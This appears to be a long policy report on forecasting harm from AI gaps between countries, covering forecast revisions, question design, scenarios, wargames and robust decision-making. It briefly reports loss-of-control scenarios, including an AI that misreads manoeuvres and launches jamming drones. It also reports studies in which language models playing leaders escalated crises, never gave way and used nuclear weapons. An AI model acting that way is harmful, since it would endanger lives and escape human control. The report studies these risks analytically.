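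Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the predictions from its 2022 tournament. An AI system had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the specialists had given an 8.6 per cent chance and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. On three standard AI tests, the specialists had given the actual results probabilities of roughly 20 to 45 per cent, and the superforecasters about 7 to 20 per cent. In 2026 the institute said recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

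These errors concern what AI can do, and a forecaster who underestimates capability may still overestimate harm. But they are a reason not to use the superforecasters' 0.01 per cent without correction, because superforecasters have the best general record yet did worse than the specialists on this subject. The institute also found no clear relation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about the long-range risk, so a government could not settle the dispute by listening only to whoever had scored best so far.

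### Forecasts that moved by years in a few months

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes its revisions, so readers can see how unstable the dates experts predict are. Its scenario *AI 2027* treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to take over coding, although some team members expected it later.

| Date | Revision |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding comes 3 to 5 years later than in the previous model |
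| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates move slightly earlier, and the team feels "somewhat more confident" |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect an AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress |

The December revision, set out in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), came as many people were moving their forecasts later. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported that the new model put superintelligence at 2034. In Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the risk expert Malcolm Murray said others had postponed their forecasts as they saw how uneven AI performance was. The Delphi panel had already given its final answers in November.

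Three months after the December revision had moved the dates later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved them earlier. It gave several reasons, including new data from METR and a shorter estimate of how long AI's time horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo had also thought that an AI would need an 80 per cent time horizon of three years before it could automate coding, but he cut this to one year because a new model, Opus 4.6, had impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

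In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added other methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any would. The confidence these methods added lasted less than three months, until METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called this very unexpected. Before that, Kokotajlo had been the most bullish of the group, giving a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

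METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and a simple calculation shows how much that range matters. Suppose that in November 2026 a milestone was still three years away at the historical rate:

| Speed of progress | Time left | Date of the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the historical rate | 28 months | March 2029 |
| 2 times | 18 months | May 2028 |
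| 3 times | 12 months | November 2027 |

The real uncertainty is larger, because the speed will not stay constant and the three years are a guess. The blogger thezvi makes the same point about small changes in acceleration in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. He thinks many of the revisions were overdue, since the companies had been describing their own acceleration for months.

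By 19 November the news had reached the defence press. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, wrote that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Several experts changing their minds together may be weaker evidence than it looks. According to thezvi, many people were reacting to the same METR report, so if METR is wrong about Anthropic, they may all be wrong.

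These forecasters were right to revise their dates publicly when new evidence arrived. But if the best-informed people can move a date by years within twelve months, the next date they give could be wrong by as much. Any estimate of harm by 2030 depends heavily on such dates. The Delphi panel answered before the 2026 revisions, and its members might well give different figures now.

### What AI forecasters can do

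AI systems now forecast almost as well as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two groups in an ongoing test called ForecastBench. Its questions come from prediction markets and from regularly updated data, such as economic statistics and counts of violent incidents. Most of the questions scored so far had answers within weeks or months.

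The test uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model scored 0.101. From the trend, the institute projected that AI would catch up around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Newer models may therefore already match the superforecasters on questions of this kind.

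Predicting wars and crises is harder. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) reviewed the field for British and American intelligence services and found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. Their report dates from April 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's models, but the two obstacles they describe would remain even for a much better model. Wars and crises are rare and often poorly recorded, which leaves little data to learn from. They also depend on the decisions of individual leaders, whose intentions are hard to discover even with secret intelligence.

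The successes they mention fit this explanation. The American military used Raven Sentry to predict Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, where attacks were frequent enough to show patterns. The company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but one correct warning is hard to judge without knowing how many false ones the system gives. Balakrishnan and colleagues see more promise in using AI to track signs of rising risk and to list possible outcomes immediately after a shock. An analyst could check both against events within weeks, unlike a forecast for 2035.

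### Why nobody can score the forecasts that matter most

Forecasters learn from their mistakes, and short-range questions give them many chances to do so. Someone who answers 200 questions a year soon finds out whether events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time. Nobody has had that practice with wars over AI. Forecasters answering short-range questions are also often right to assume that things will stay as they are. That assumption would have been correct for most of the weeks before the First World War, but it would have missed the outbreak.

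Even a perfect record of outcomes would be little help in judging the accuracy of very small probabilities. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 per cent and a forecaster says 0.01 per cent. On average, this hundredfold error worsens the forecaster's Brier score by only about 0.0001. The gap in Brier scores between superforecasters and the best AI model in October 2025 was 200 times as large. But if the event would kill 10 million people, the expected death toll is 100,000 using the true probability and 1,000 using the forecaster's.

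Waiting does not help much either. Take two forecasters who disagree about the same catastrophe, one giving it an 18 per cent chance every five years and the other 1 per cent, and a reader who begins by trusting them equally. If five years pass without a catastrophe, Bayes' rule gives the reader's new confidence in the first forecaster:

0.82 / (0.82 + 0.99) ≈ 0.45

Five years without a catastrophe have lowered the reader's confidence in the first forecaster from 50 to 45 per cent. To become 95 per cent sure that the second forecaster was right, the reader would need 16 such periods in a row, or 80 years. Deciding between forecasts of 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent with the same confidence would take almost 1,500 years, and AI would not stay the same for that long. A catastrophe would immediately raise the reader's confidence in the first forecaster to about 95 per cent, but that evidence would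 come too late to be of much use.

### Writing a better question

Some of the confusion in the published figures comes from the questions, and that part can be fixed. A poor question about AI gaps might read:

> If one country gets far ahead in AI, will the consequences be catastrophic?

Two people could answer 5 and 50 per cent and agree about everything except the meaning of "far ahead" and "catastrophic". The question has no date, so it can never resolve as "no". Nor does it name anyone to decide whether the consequences came from AI. A better version is longer and duller:

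> Suppose that from October to December 2027 Epoch AI's Capabilities Index shows either the United States or China an average of at least 12 months ahead of the other, by Epoch's published method for comparing countries. Will fighting with the two governments on opposite sides cause at least 1,000 battle-related deaths from 1 January 2028 to 31 December 2032, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's best estimates? The question is void if neither country has such a lead or if Epoch no longer publishes the comparison.

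| Element | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | "Far ahead" | An average lead of at least 12 months on a named index |
| Harm | "Catastrophic" | At least 1,000 battle-related deaths |
| Date | None | End of 2032 |
| Source | None | Uppsala Conflict Data Program |
| If the condition fails | Unclear | No score |

Averaging over three months prevents a single model release, which can change the measured lag overnight, from deciding whether the condition is met. The Uppsala programme, a university project that counts deaths in armed conflicts, already publishes low, best and high estimates each year. Using its totals also avoids an argument about whether AI caused the war.

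A single threshold would still not show how large the harm could be, so the same forecaster should also give probabilities for thresholds of 100,000 and 10 million deaths. Suppose the forecaster gave 3 per cent for the original threshold, 1.5 per cent for 100,000 deaths and 0.3 per cent for 10 million. The expected toll would be at least 31,000 deaths, with 30,000 of those coming from the 0.3 per cent chance of 10 million. If that chance rose to 0.6 per cent, the minimum expected toll would almost double, while the answer to the original question stayed at 3 per cent.

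To learn whether the lead makes a difference, the organiser needs a second question that is identical except that the lead is shorter than 12 months. If the answers were 3 per cent with a long lead and 2 per cent with a shorter one, something other than the lead might still explain the difference. For example, a 12-month lead might result from very strict export controls, and the hostility behind those controls might make war more likely regardless of the AI gap. Forecasters could answer separately for futures with and without stricter controls. This would reduce the problem, but each question would then depend on a less likely combination of conditions.

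Conditional forecasts are even harder to score when the condition is rare. In Epoch's comparison up to the end of 2025, the lag averaged 7 months, so a three-month average of 12 months would be unusual. If that had a 10 per cent chance of happening, the question would be void nine times out of ten. If the chance of war after such a long lag were 3 per cent, the chance of recording a "yes" would be 0.3 per cent.

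A precise question also covers only one kind of harm. The Uppsala figures for battle-related deaths leave out people who die of hunger or disease because of a war. If the leading country used its advantage to force a third country into permanent dependence without fighting, the question would resolve as "no".

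## What can scenarios and games show that a probability cannot?

A forecast can give a war over AI a 3 per cent chance without describing how the war would start or what might prevent it. Scenarios and games can supply those details. A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, not a prediction. In a game, people play governments or companies and make their decisions, so the outcome can surprise the game's designers. Neither method can measure how likely a future is, but both can reveal dangers that nobody had thought to ask forecasters about.

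### How to build a set of scenarios

Strategists such as Herman Kahn at RAND pioneered scenario analysis in the 1960s. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), it became well known in business because Shell used it to get through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors.

Scenario writers often start by picking the few uncertainties that would change the outcome most and giving each one two possible values. They then write a scenario for every combination of values, checking that its parts fit together. Finally, they name signs that would show which of these futures is arriving.

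Three uncertainties with two possible values each give 8 combinations, and ten give 1,024. A computer can generate and test that many scenarios, but that is too many for people to read. Scenario writers therefore have to leave out most uncertainties, and what their scenarios can show depends largely on which uncertainties they keep.

### Eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman (2026) build their scenarios from three uncertainties in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Foreign Affairs* article. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who used to build AI systems for the government. The first uncertainty is whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", meaning that it hits limits for a while and remains much better at some tasks than others. The second is whether catching up with a breakthrough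 is easy or hard, and the third is whether China is racing to the frontier or holding back to copy and spread what others invent.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | What they expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Holding back | The United States alone at the top, and other countries uneasy about it |
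| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Very powerful AI spreads widely, perhaps to rogue states |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Holding back | A brief American lead |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long contest in innovation, with lower stakes |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Holding back | A comfortable American lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A race to spread each country's systems abroad |
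| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Holding back | A contest over sales and standards, like the one over 5G |

The kind of harm clearly changes from world to world, although they do not estimate the harm in each. In World One, they worry most about losing control of AI and about escalation between the two powers. In World Three, the danger also comes from small groups and rogue states, so a deal between Washington and Beijing would not be enough. In World Seven, it comes from countries building their digital infrastructure on Chinese models that could spy on them. A single probability of catastrophe would combine these dangers, although a government would need different defences against each.

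American export controls on advanced chips show how the scheme works. In World One, Washington tightens the controls as far as it can enforce them, at every layer of the supply chain, because whoever reaches superintelligence first may keep the advantage. In World Seven, the controls are less useful because China can get around them by quickly copying American technology. In extreme cases, they could set the United States back in the competition to spread its AI systems abroad.

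Worlds One and Seven differ in two ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. World Five differs from World Seven only in that catching up is hard, and there the controls remain valuable. Whether controls are worth having therefore seems to depend on how easy it is to catch up, while the prospect of superintelligence mostly affects how strict they should be. Two officials who argue about chip controls may disagree about how fast China can copy, which they could investigate.

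The scheme also groups under "easy" two cases that Sullivan and Feldman themselves distinguish. American controls are almost useless if catching up is easy because China has its own supply of advanced chips, but they can still give the United States more time if it is easy because of distillation or theft. Sullivan is also not a neutral judge of this policy, since he was in office when the United States began restricting chip exports to China in 2022.

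To find out which scenario is unfolding, they want intelligence agencies to track the pace of progress, how quickly others replicate new capabilities, and shifts in Chinese investment. But they set no thresholds for these measures. Chinese models have lately trailed American ones by six or seven months, and analysts could disagree about whether that shows catching up is easy or hard.

Some of the worlds may not last. In World Two, the United States leads and China is not racing, but Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost overnight if the United States reaches superintelligence. World Two would then turn into World One just when the American lead became most valuable. American policy can also change which world the country is in, because tighter controls make catching up harder.

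The scheme takes the American point of view, and third countries appear in it mainly as allies or customers. The Indian or Brazilian government would probably choose different uncertainties, such as whether the leading country will keep selling access to its best models.

### RAND's futures and one long story

Another set, from RAND, has eight scenarios that differ in how centralized the development of AGI is and how world politics turns out. RAND's announcement describes three. In "Cold War 2", decentralized development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralized development strengthens the United States and leaves others behind. In "The Corked Bottle", the world stops developing AGI after a large-scale AI malfunction.

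Both sets contain eight scenarios, but they overlap less than that might imply. Sullivan and Feldman treat centralization as a choice Washington might face in World One, between a single national project and several competing laboratories, while RAND uses it as one of the main differences between its futures. RAND also defines its futures partly by their political outcome, whereas Sullivan and Feldman vary the causes and leave open who comes out ahead. None of Sullivan and Feldman's worlds resembles RAND's "The Corked Bottle", because none of the three questions behind them allows for a worldwide halt.

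RAND chose its eight futures for the size of their effects, which it calls "perhaps unlikely but significant". Giving each future a one-in-eight chance would therefore be a mistake.

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a single detailed story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, races against American rivals and DeepCent, China's leading company, and uses AI to speed up its own research. During 2027, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence. Kokotajlo and Lifland introduced it as a concrete scenario and said they were "highly uncertain" about it.

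A story with dates and numbers can turn out to be wrong in ways that anyone can check. In February 2026 the team marked its own predictions for 2025, in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Its overall estimate was that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The individual results varied a lot:

| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
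| A score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the middle of the year, up from 72 | 74.5 per cent |
| Yearly revenue of $18 billion for the leading company | About $20 billion for OpenAI |
| A company worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI, in October |
| Rivals 3 to 9 months behind the leading company | Top American companies within 0 to 2 months of each other |

The 65 per cent figure depends on how the team combined its results. The team averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. A plain average of all 15 gives 75 per cent, and the median is 84 per cent. The result for coding time horizons also depends on which prediction is used. Progress was at 66 per cent of the pace shown in a graph the team published with an error, but at 104 per cent of the pace in a typical run of its model that matched the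 story.

One reader objected that the team had put the lead at zero to two months without saying which company was ahead, and thought some predictions were too vague to grade, such as one that developers would "frequently" update their models. These complaints are fair, but few scenario writers publish their errors at all.

The team also used the grade to work out new dates. If progress continued at the same pace, allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, AI would go from automating all coding to superintelligence between about mid-2028 and mid-2030. The two graders' own forecasts were later, with Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of all coding in 2029 and Lifland's in the early 2030s. The grading covers only the first months of the story, which are mostly about products and research, so it does not test what the story assumes about governments, whose decisions would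 determine much of the harm.

### The cost of detail

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepts that a detailed story is unlikely to come true. He says vague statements are more likely to be right, but working through the details produces specific hypotheses, which are useful even if a particular one is improbable. The AI 2027 team tried to make its story as plausible as it could at that level of detail.

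A story's probability falls quickly as steps are added. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. With twenty such steps, the chance is about 1 per cent. A reader who finds every step believable can easily conclude that the whole story is likely.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters in 1982. They asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the same break would happen and the Soviet Union would invade Poland. A break and an invasion together cannot be more likely than a break alone, but the second group gave the combination an average probability about three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason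 for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

Successful scenarios can mislead too. Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of his co-authors, calls it remarkably accurate but lists several misses. For example, the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, about a year and a half earlier than he had written, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. His record is a good reason to read his next scenario, but it is weak evidence about scenarios in general, because people rarely go back to check the many that failed.

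Writing more than one ending makes readers less likely to fix on a single story. The European think tank CFG gives each of its AI scenarios two endings. In one scenario, "Plateau", a shortage of data slows progress and models still make basic reasoning errors in 2026. That scenario already looks wrong on timing, which is useful to see because a government that had planned for a plateau would know to revise its plan.

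### How a game works

A written scenario contains only the reactions its writer thought of. In a game, different people decide how each side reacts, and they have their own aims and don't know everything their opponents have done.

*Intelligence Rising*, a game about an AI race, grew out of role-playing exercises that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. Two of the four teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team chooses two policy actions, described in its own words, and divides its AI research among projects on a chart that shows which advances depend on others.

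Each team commits to its moves before learning what the others have done, and can keep its actions and research secret. A facilitator then works out the results of all the moves together, considering each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and often rolling dice. If the teams have signed a treaty, the facilitator may ask each one privately whether it is complying.

Near the end of the game, one or more teams may build "radically transformative AI", the most advanced level. Each team that does so rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everyone. A close finish is therefore dangerous because more teams are likely to build such a system. If each team had an 80 per cent chance of building a safe one, the chance of a good ending would be 80 per cent with one finisher but only 51 per cent with three.

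### What happened in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. The other 38 were for existing groups, usually of 8 to 12 people. Most of these were for universities, students, training courses or think tanks, and four were for AI companies. They do not list government as a type of group, though they class three games as "other".

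Several of the patterns they report bear directly on AI gaps:

- In quite a few games, the team or bloc in second place attacked to stop the leader from getting radically transformative AI.
- More than one team often reached it on the final turn, so the leader's advantage had disappeared by then.
- Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events, and it often surprised the victims late in the game.
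- Few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when one did, somebody usually cheated.
- Conflict over Taiwan slowed AI research but did not usually decide the result.

The attacks fit the theory of preventive war. Together with the close finishes, they suggest that a country could start a war over a lead that was about to vanish anyway. The best endings came when the teams recognized the danger early, built trust over several turns and agreed on thorough checks. The facilitators also came to think that an agreement had to guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments, since a state that feared for its existence was more likely to attack.

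These patterns are weak evidence about the real world, for reasons that Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. They mostly report the patterns as "often" or "common" rather than as counts, and the facilitators filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 games. The three facilitators also helped to design the game, ran it, recalled what had happened and co-wrote the paper.

Some of the game's results follow from its rules. The designers set it up so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so the finding that governments were too slow partly reflects that assumption. They also made AI progress faster than they expected, although the faster pace later turned out to be surprisingly accurate. Because the game has a last turn, a team that is behind knows when its final chance has come, which real governments do not know. The game may therefore exaggerate how often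 the runner-up attacks.

The results also depend on who plays. Most players came from Europe and the United States, and they were less comfortable playing China than playing Western governments. The facilitators report that the Chinese team usually acted more consistently than the American team to reduce the risk of catastrophe. That shows how mostly Western players imagine the Chinese government would act, and it would be unwise to base a policy on it.

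### When language models play

Language models can play many more games than busy officials can. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), a model played eight nations at once over 14 simulated days, choosing from a fixed list of actions. Another model acted as umpire and described the consequences. The researchers repeated this with five models and three starting situations, and scored each run for escalation. Several models tended to escalate.

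*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared human experts with players simulated by AI models in the same US-China crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The two groups played separately. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The models' decisions also depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation, but hardly at all on what kind of opponent they faced.

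A similar difference appeared in RAND's wargames of the 1950s. *Human vs. Machine* cites research by Emery, a historian of those games, who found that replacing human players with computer models made play more "rational" but also led to more use of nuclear weapons.

Payne, of King's College London, ran a newer and longer set of games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew it was an accident.

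No model gave way or withdrew, even when it was losing badly. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and the models used nuclear weapons with little sign of the nuclear taboo, though strategic nuclear attacks were rare.

The effect of a deadline was striking. Payne's win rates imply these results for games between different models:

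| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

When these two models played each other, Claude won all three games without a deadline and GPT-5.2 won all three with one. If they had been evenly matched, such a complete reversal would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. The crises differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation. But the result supports the suspicion that a fixed last turn changes how players behave. A designer who used only one kind of game would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models.

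No people played Payne's game, so it cannot show what a human leader would have done in the same crisis. The rules may also have encouraged escalation, since accidents could only make an action more aggressive. The results are poor evidence of how presidents would behave, but they are more useful as a warning to governments that might use such models for advice in a crisis. Developers have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

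### What a few dozen games can measure

Defenders of games and scenarios reply that nobody should read them as frequencies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe *Intelligence Rising* as mainly educational. They cite Bartels, who lists four purposes for policy games (exploring how experts think a problem works, comparing decisions under different conditions, finding new options, and judging players' performance) and does not include estimating the chance of a war.

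Some arithmetic supports this reply. If a route to disaster has a 5 per cent chance of coming up in any one game, the chance of seeing it at least once in 43 games is 1 − 0.95^43, or about 89 per cent. A few dozen games are therefore quite good at uncovering unusual routes, but much worse at measuring how common a route is. If the runner-up attacked in 20 of 43 games, the true rate in the game could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 61 per cent, and the rate in the real world could be different.

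A government can act on a previously overlooked route to harm without knowing its probability. Players who lost their lead to a theft late in the game learned to check their security earlier, and a real laboratory could do the same at modest cost. An expensive or dangerous response, such as attacking a rival's data centres, would need much better evidence than a scenario in which the rival attacks first.

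But people sometimes go beyond this limited use. After watching the games, the facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* became much more worried about a direct military conflict over AI. Because they had written the rules and decided the results of the moves, their greater worry is partly a response to their own assumptions, though the games may also have shown them a real danger.

Games could provide stronger evidence if organizers changed one condition at a time. For example, they could run the same game with a six-month lead and with a two-year lead, and count how often the follower attacked. If the longer lead raised the rate of attacks from 30 to 60 per cent, they would need about 42 games of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even that large a difference by the usual statistical standard. The total of 84 games is roughly twice as many as the facilitators described from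 almost four years of *Intelligence Rising*. Language models could play 84 games far sooner, but the results would show how the models behave rather than how people do.

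## How can a government choose when the estimates span orders of magnitude?

A government can often choose a policy without a precise estimate of the harm from an AI gap, because many choices depend only on whether the expected harm is above or below some threshold. Combining the estimates for the five links between a lead and its harm gives a range far too wide to plan around. Analysts have developed methods for such situations, mostly for problems like water supply and climate change. They test each policy against many possible futures, look for one that does acceptably in most of them, and decide in advance what would make them change course.

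### Multiplying the links

Suppose an analyst estimates the size of the lead, how long it lasts, how well it turns into power, how the states act, and how much damage follows. For each link, the analyst is 90 per cent sure of a range whose high end is ten times its low end. The range for the total harm is narrower than 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, because some links will probably turn out higher than expected and others lower. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the high end of the total divided by the low end is:

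10^√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 10^√5 ≈ 170

If the errors all move together, the ratio is 100,000. If each link's range spanned a factor of three instead of ten, the ratio would be about 12 for independent errors and 243 for errors that move together.

Errors probably do move together to some extent. An analyst who underestimates how fast AI can improve itself will probably underestimate how large the lead gets, how long it lasts and how quickly it produces weapons. For a correlation of r between each pair of errors, the ratio is 10^√(5 + 20r):

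| Correlation between errors | High end divided by low end | Average harm divided by median harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 7,500 | 39 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 460 |

Even a weak correlation between the errors widens the range about sixfold. But some errors could offset each other. For example, a leader whose lead lasts longer than expected has less reason to rush into using it.

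The last column matters to anyone who reports only the median. If the median harm is $1 billion, the average is $3.4 billion if the errors are independent and about $460 billion if they move together, because a few extreme futures raise the average. A government that budgeted for the median might prepare for only a small fraction of the expected harm.

Research on a single link helps most when that link is far less certain than the others. If the errors are independent and each of the five links has a range of ten, settling one link completely only reduces the total range from 170 to 100. If one link instead has a range of 1,000, the total range is about 4,000. Settling that link would reduce it to 100, while settling any other would reduce it only to about 2,900.

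Multiplying the estimates for each step also leaves out routes to harm that skip a step, such as a preventive war over an AI system that never worked. An analyst has to estimate the harm from these routes separately and add it to the total.

### The damage from one war

The harm from even a fairly specific event is hard to estimate. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates the cost of 12 published scenarios in which AI escapes human control. In one, an AI system misreads Chinese military manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, and the resulting clashes escalate. The estimated cost is $5.5 trillion, with a range from $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

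The $5.5 trillion is the average of two earlier estimates for a conflict over Taiwan, 1 per cent and 10 per cent of world output. The lower estimate seems to come from Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, published in 2022. Rhodium considered a Chinese blockade of Taiwan without sanctions or military escalation, and found "well over two trillion dollars" of economic activity at risk. The largest part was up to $1.6 trillion a year in revenue for companies that need Taiwanese chips. But Rhodium did not estimate lost GDP and gave no figure of 1 per cent, so if it is the source, the lower estimate has little support.

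The higher estimate is close to a newer one from Bloomberg Economics (2026), which puts the first-year loss from a war between the United States and China at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 per cent of world GDP. Much of the gap between the low and high estimates therefore reflects the difference between a blockade and a war, and their average of $5.5 trillion is not a good estimate for either.

Even the estimate for a war depends on a few assumptions. Bloomberg Economics assumed that output in industries that use chips would fall in line with the supply of chips. If all those industries stopped, the loss would exceed 15 per cent of world GDP, or more than $16 trillion. Stockpiles of chips would reduce the loss. Bloomberg also assumed that the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific, that neither power strikes the other's homeland, and that nobody uses nuclear weapons.

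Some third countries would lose a larger share of their income than the United States, one of the combatants. The estimated first-year losses are 23 per cent of GDP for South Korea, 14.7 for Japan, 10.9 for the European Union and 8 for India, compared with 6.6 for the United States.

None of these figures includes a monetary value for deaths. In their stories about pandemics and human extinction, Stix and colleagues sometimes value a life at $50,000, following the American judge Richard Posner. At that value, the deaths in a war that killed 10 million people would add $0.5 trillion to the cost. At $10 million a life, closer to what American agencies use for safety rules, they would add $100 trillion. Across all 12 stories, the estimates run from $3 billion for a theft by hacking to $543.5 trillion for human extinction, a ratio of about 180,000. A tenfold range is therefore realistic only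 after someone has specified the event and decided what to count.

### How robust decision-making works

Policy analysts usually settle on probabilities, calculate the expected result of each policy and recommend the best one. This works well for risks such as house fires, but not when the parties cannot agree on the probabilities.

Robust decision-making reverses the order. Researchers at RAND did most of the work on it, and Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) give a short introduction in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. In a set of slides, Lempert calls it an "agree on decision" approach, because people who disagree about the future may still be able to agree on what to do. It has five main steps:

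1. Analysts and officials list the possible policies, the uncertainties they cannot control, the models that connect policies to results, and the measures of success. A third country worried about an AI gap might list the length of the lead and the leader's intentions as uncertainties. Its measures might be income, lives and political independence, and it can keep these separate instead of turning them all into money.
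2. A computer runs the models thousands or even millions of times, with a different combination of assumptions each time. Each run shows what would follow if its assumptions were true.
3. Analysts find the runs in which a policy fails, either because it misses a target or because another policy would have done much better. They then use statistical software to find a simple description of the assumptions that these runs share.
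4. They change the policy to deal with those failures, or invent a new one, and run the models again.
5. Officials compare what each surviving policy costs and what it protects against, and choose.

The simple description in the third step should cover most of the failures without covering many successes. In Sytsma's simulations, for example, "AI speeds up its own improvement" covers 96 per cent of the runs that ended in a hundredfold income gap, and about 78 per cent of the runs that fit the description ended in one. Officials can debate one such sentence much more easily than a dozen parameters.

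Analysts disagree about what makes a policy robust. Some accept slightly worse results in the expected future if the policy depends less on assumptions that may be wrong. Others want a policy that does well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures, or one that keeps options open. These standards can favour different policies, so analysts have to say which one they are using.

The method suits problems with deep uncertainty, many possible policies and consequences too complex to work out by hand. If the probabilities are well known, the usual calculation of expected loss is simpler and generally better. If a government has only two options and both are bad, simulation will not make either of them robust.

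Analysts have used robust decision-making for greenhouse gas policy since the 1990s and for water planning in southern California. Popper (2022) applies it to national security in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*. For AI, the LessWrong post *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* recommends generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in almost all of them. Sytsma's study of economic dominance comes fairly close to this, but he tests only two kinds of policy and does not redesign the ones that fail.

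### A third country's choice

The choice of decision rule can change which policy a government picks. In an invented example, a third country without a frontier AI developer is considering three policies. It could buy access to the leader's models, which is cheap but leaves it dependent on the leader. It could pay for its own frontier programme. Or it could join the leader and other states in limiting the most dangerous systems, with inspections.

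The lead might fade, the leader might keep it and use it with restraint, or the leader might use it to coerce others. The government gives these futures probabilities of 50, 45 and 5 per cent. Its analysts score the losses on a scale of points:

| Policy | Lead fades | Restraint | Coercion | Expected loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy access | 1 | 2 | 100 | 6.4 | 60 |
| Own frontier programme | 10 | 12 | 40 | 12.4 | 10 |
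| Joint monitored limits | 6 | 8 | 46 | 8.9 | 6 |

The expected loss from buying access is 0.50 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.4, the lowest of the three. A government that trusts its probabilities should buy access.

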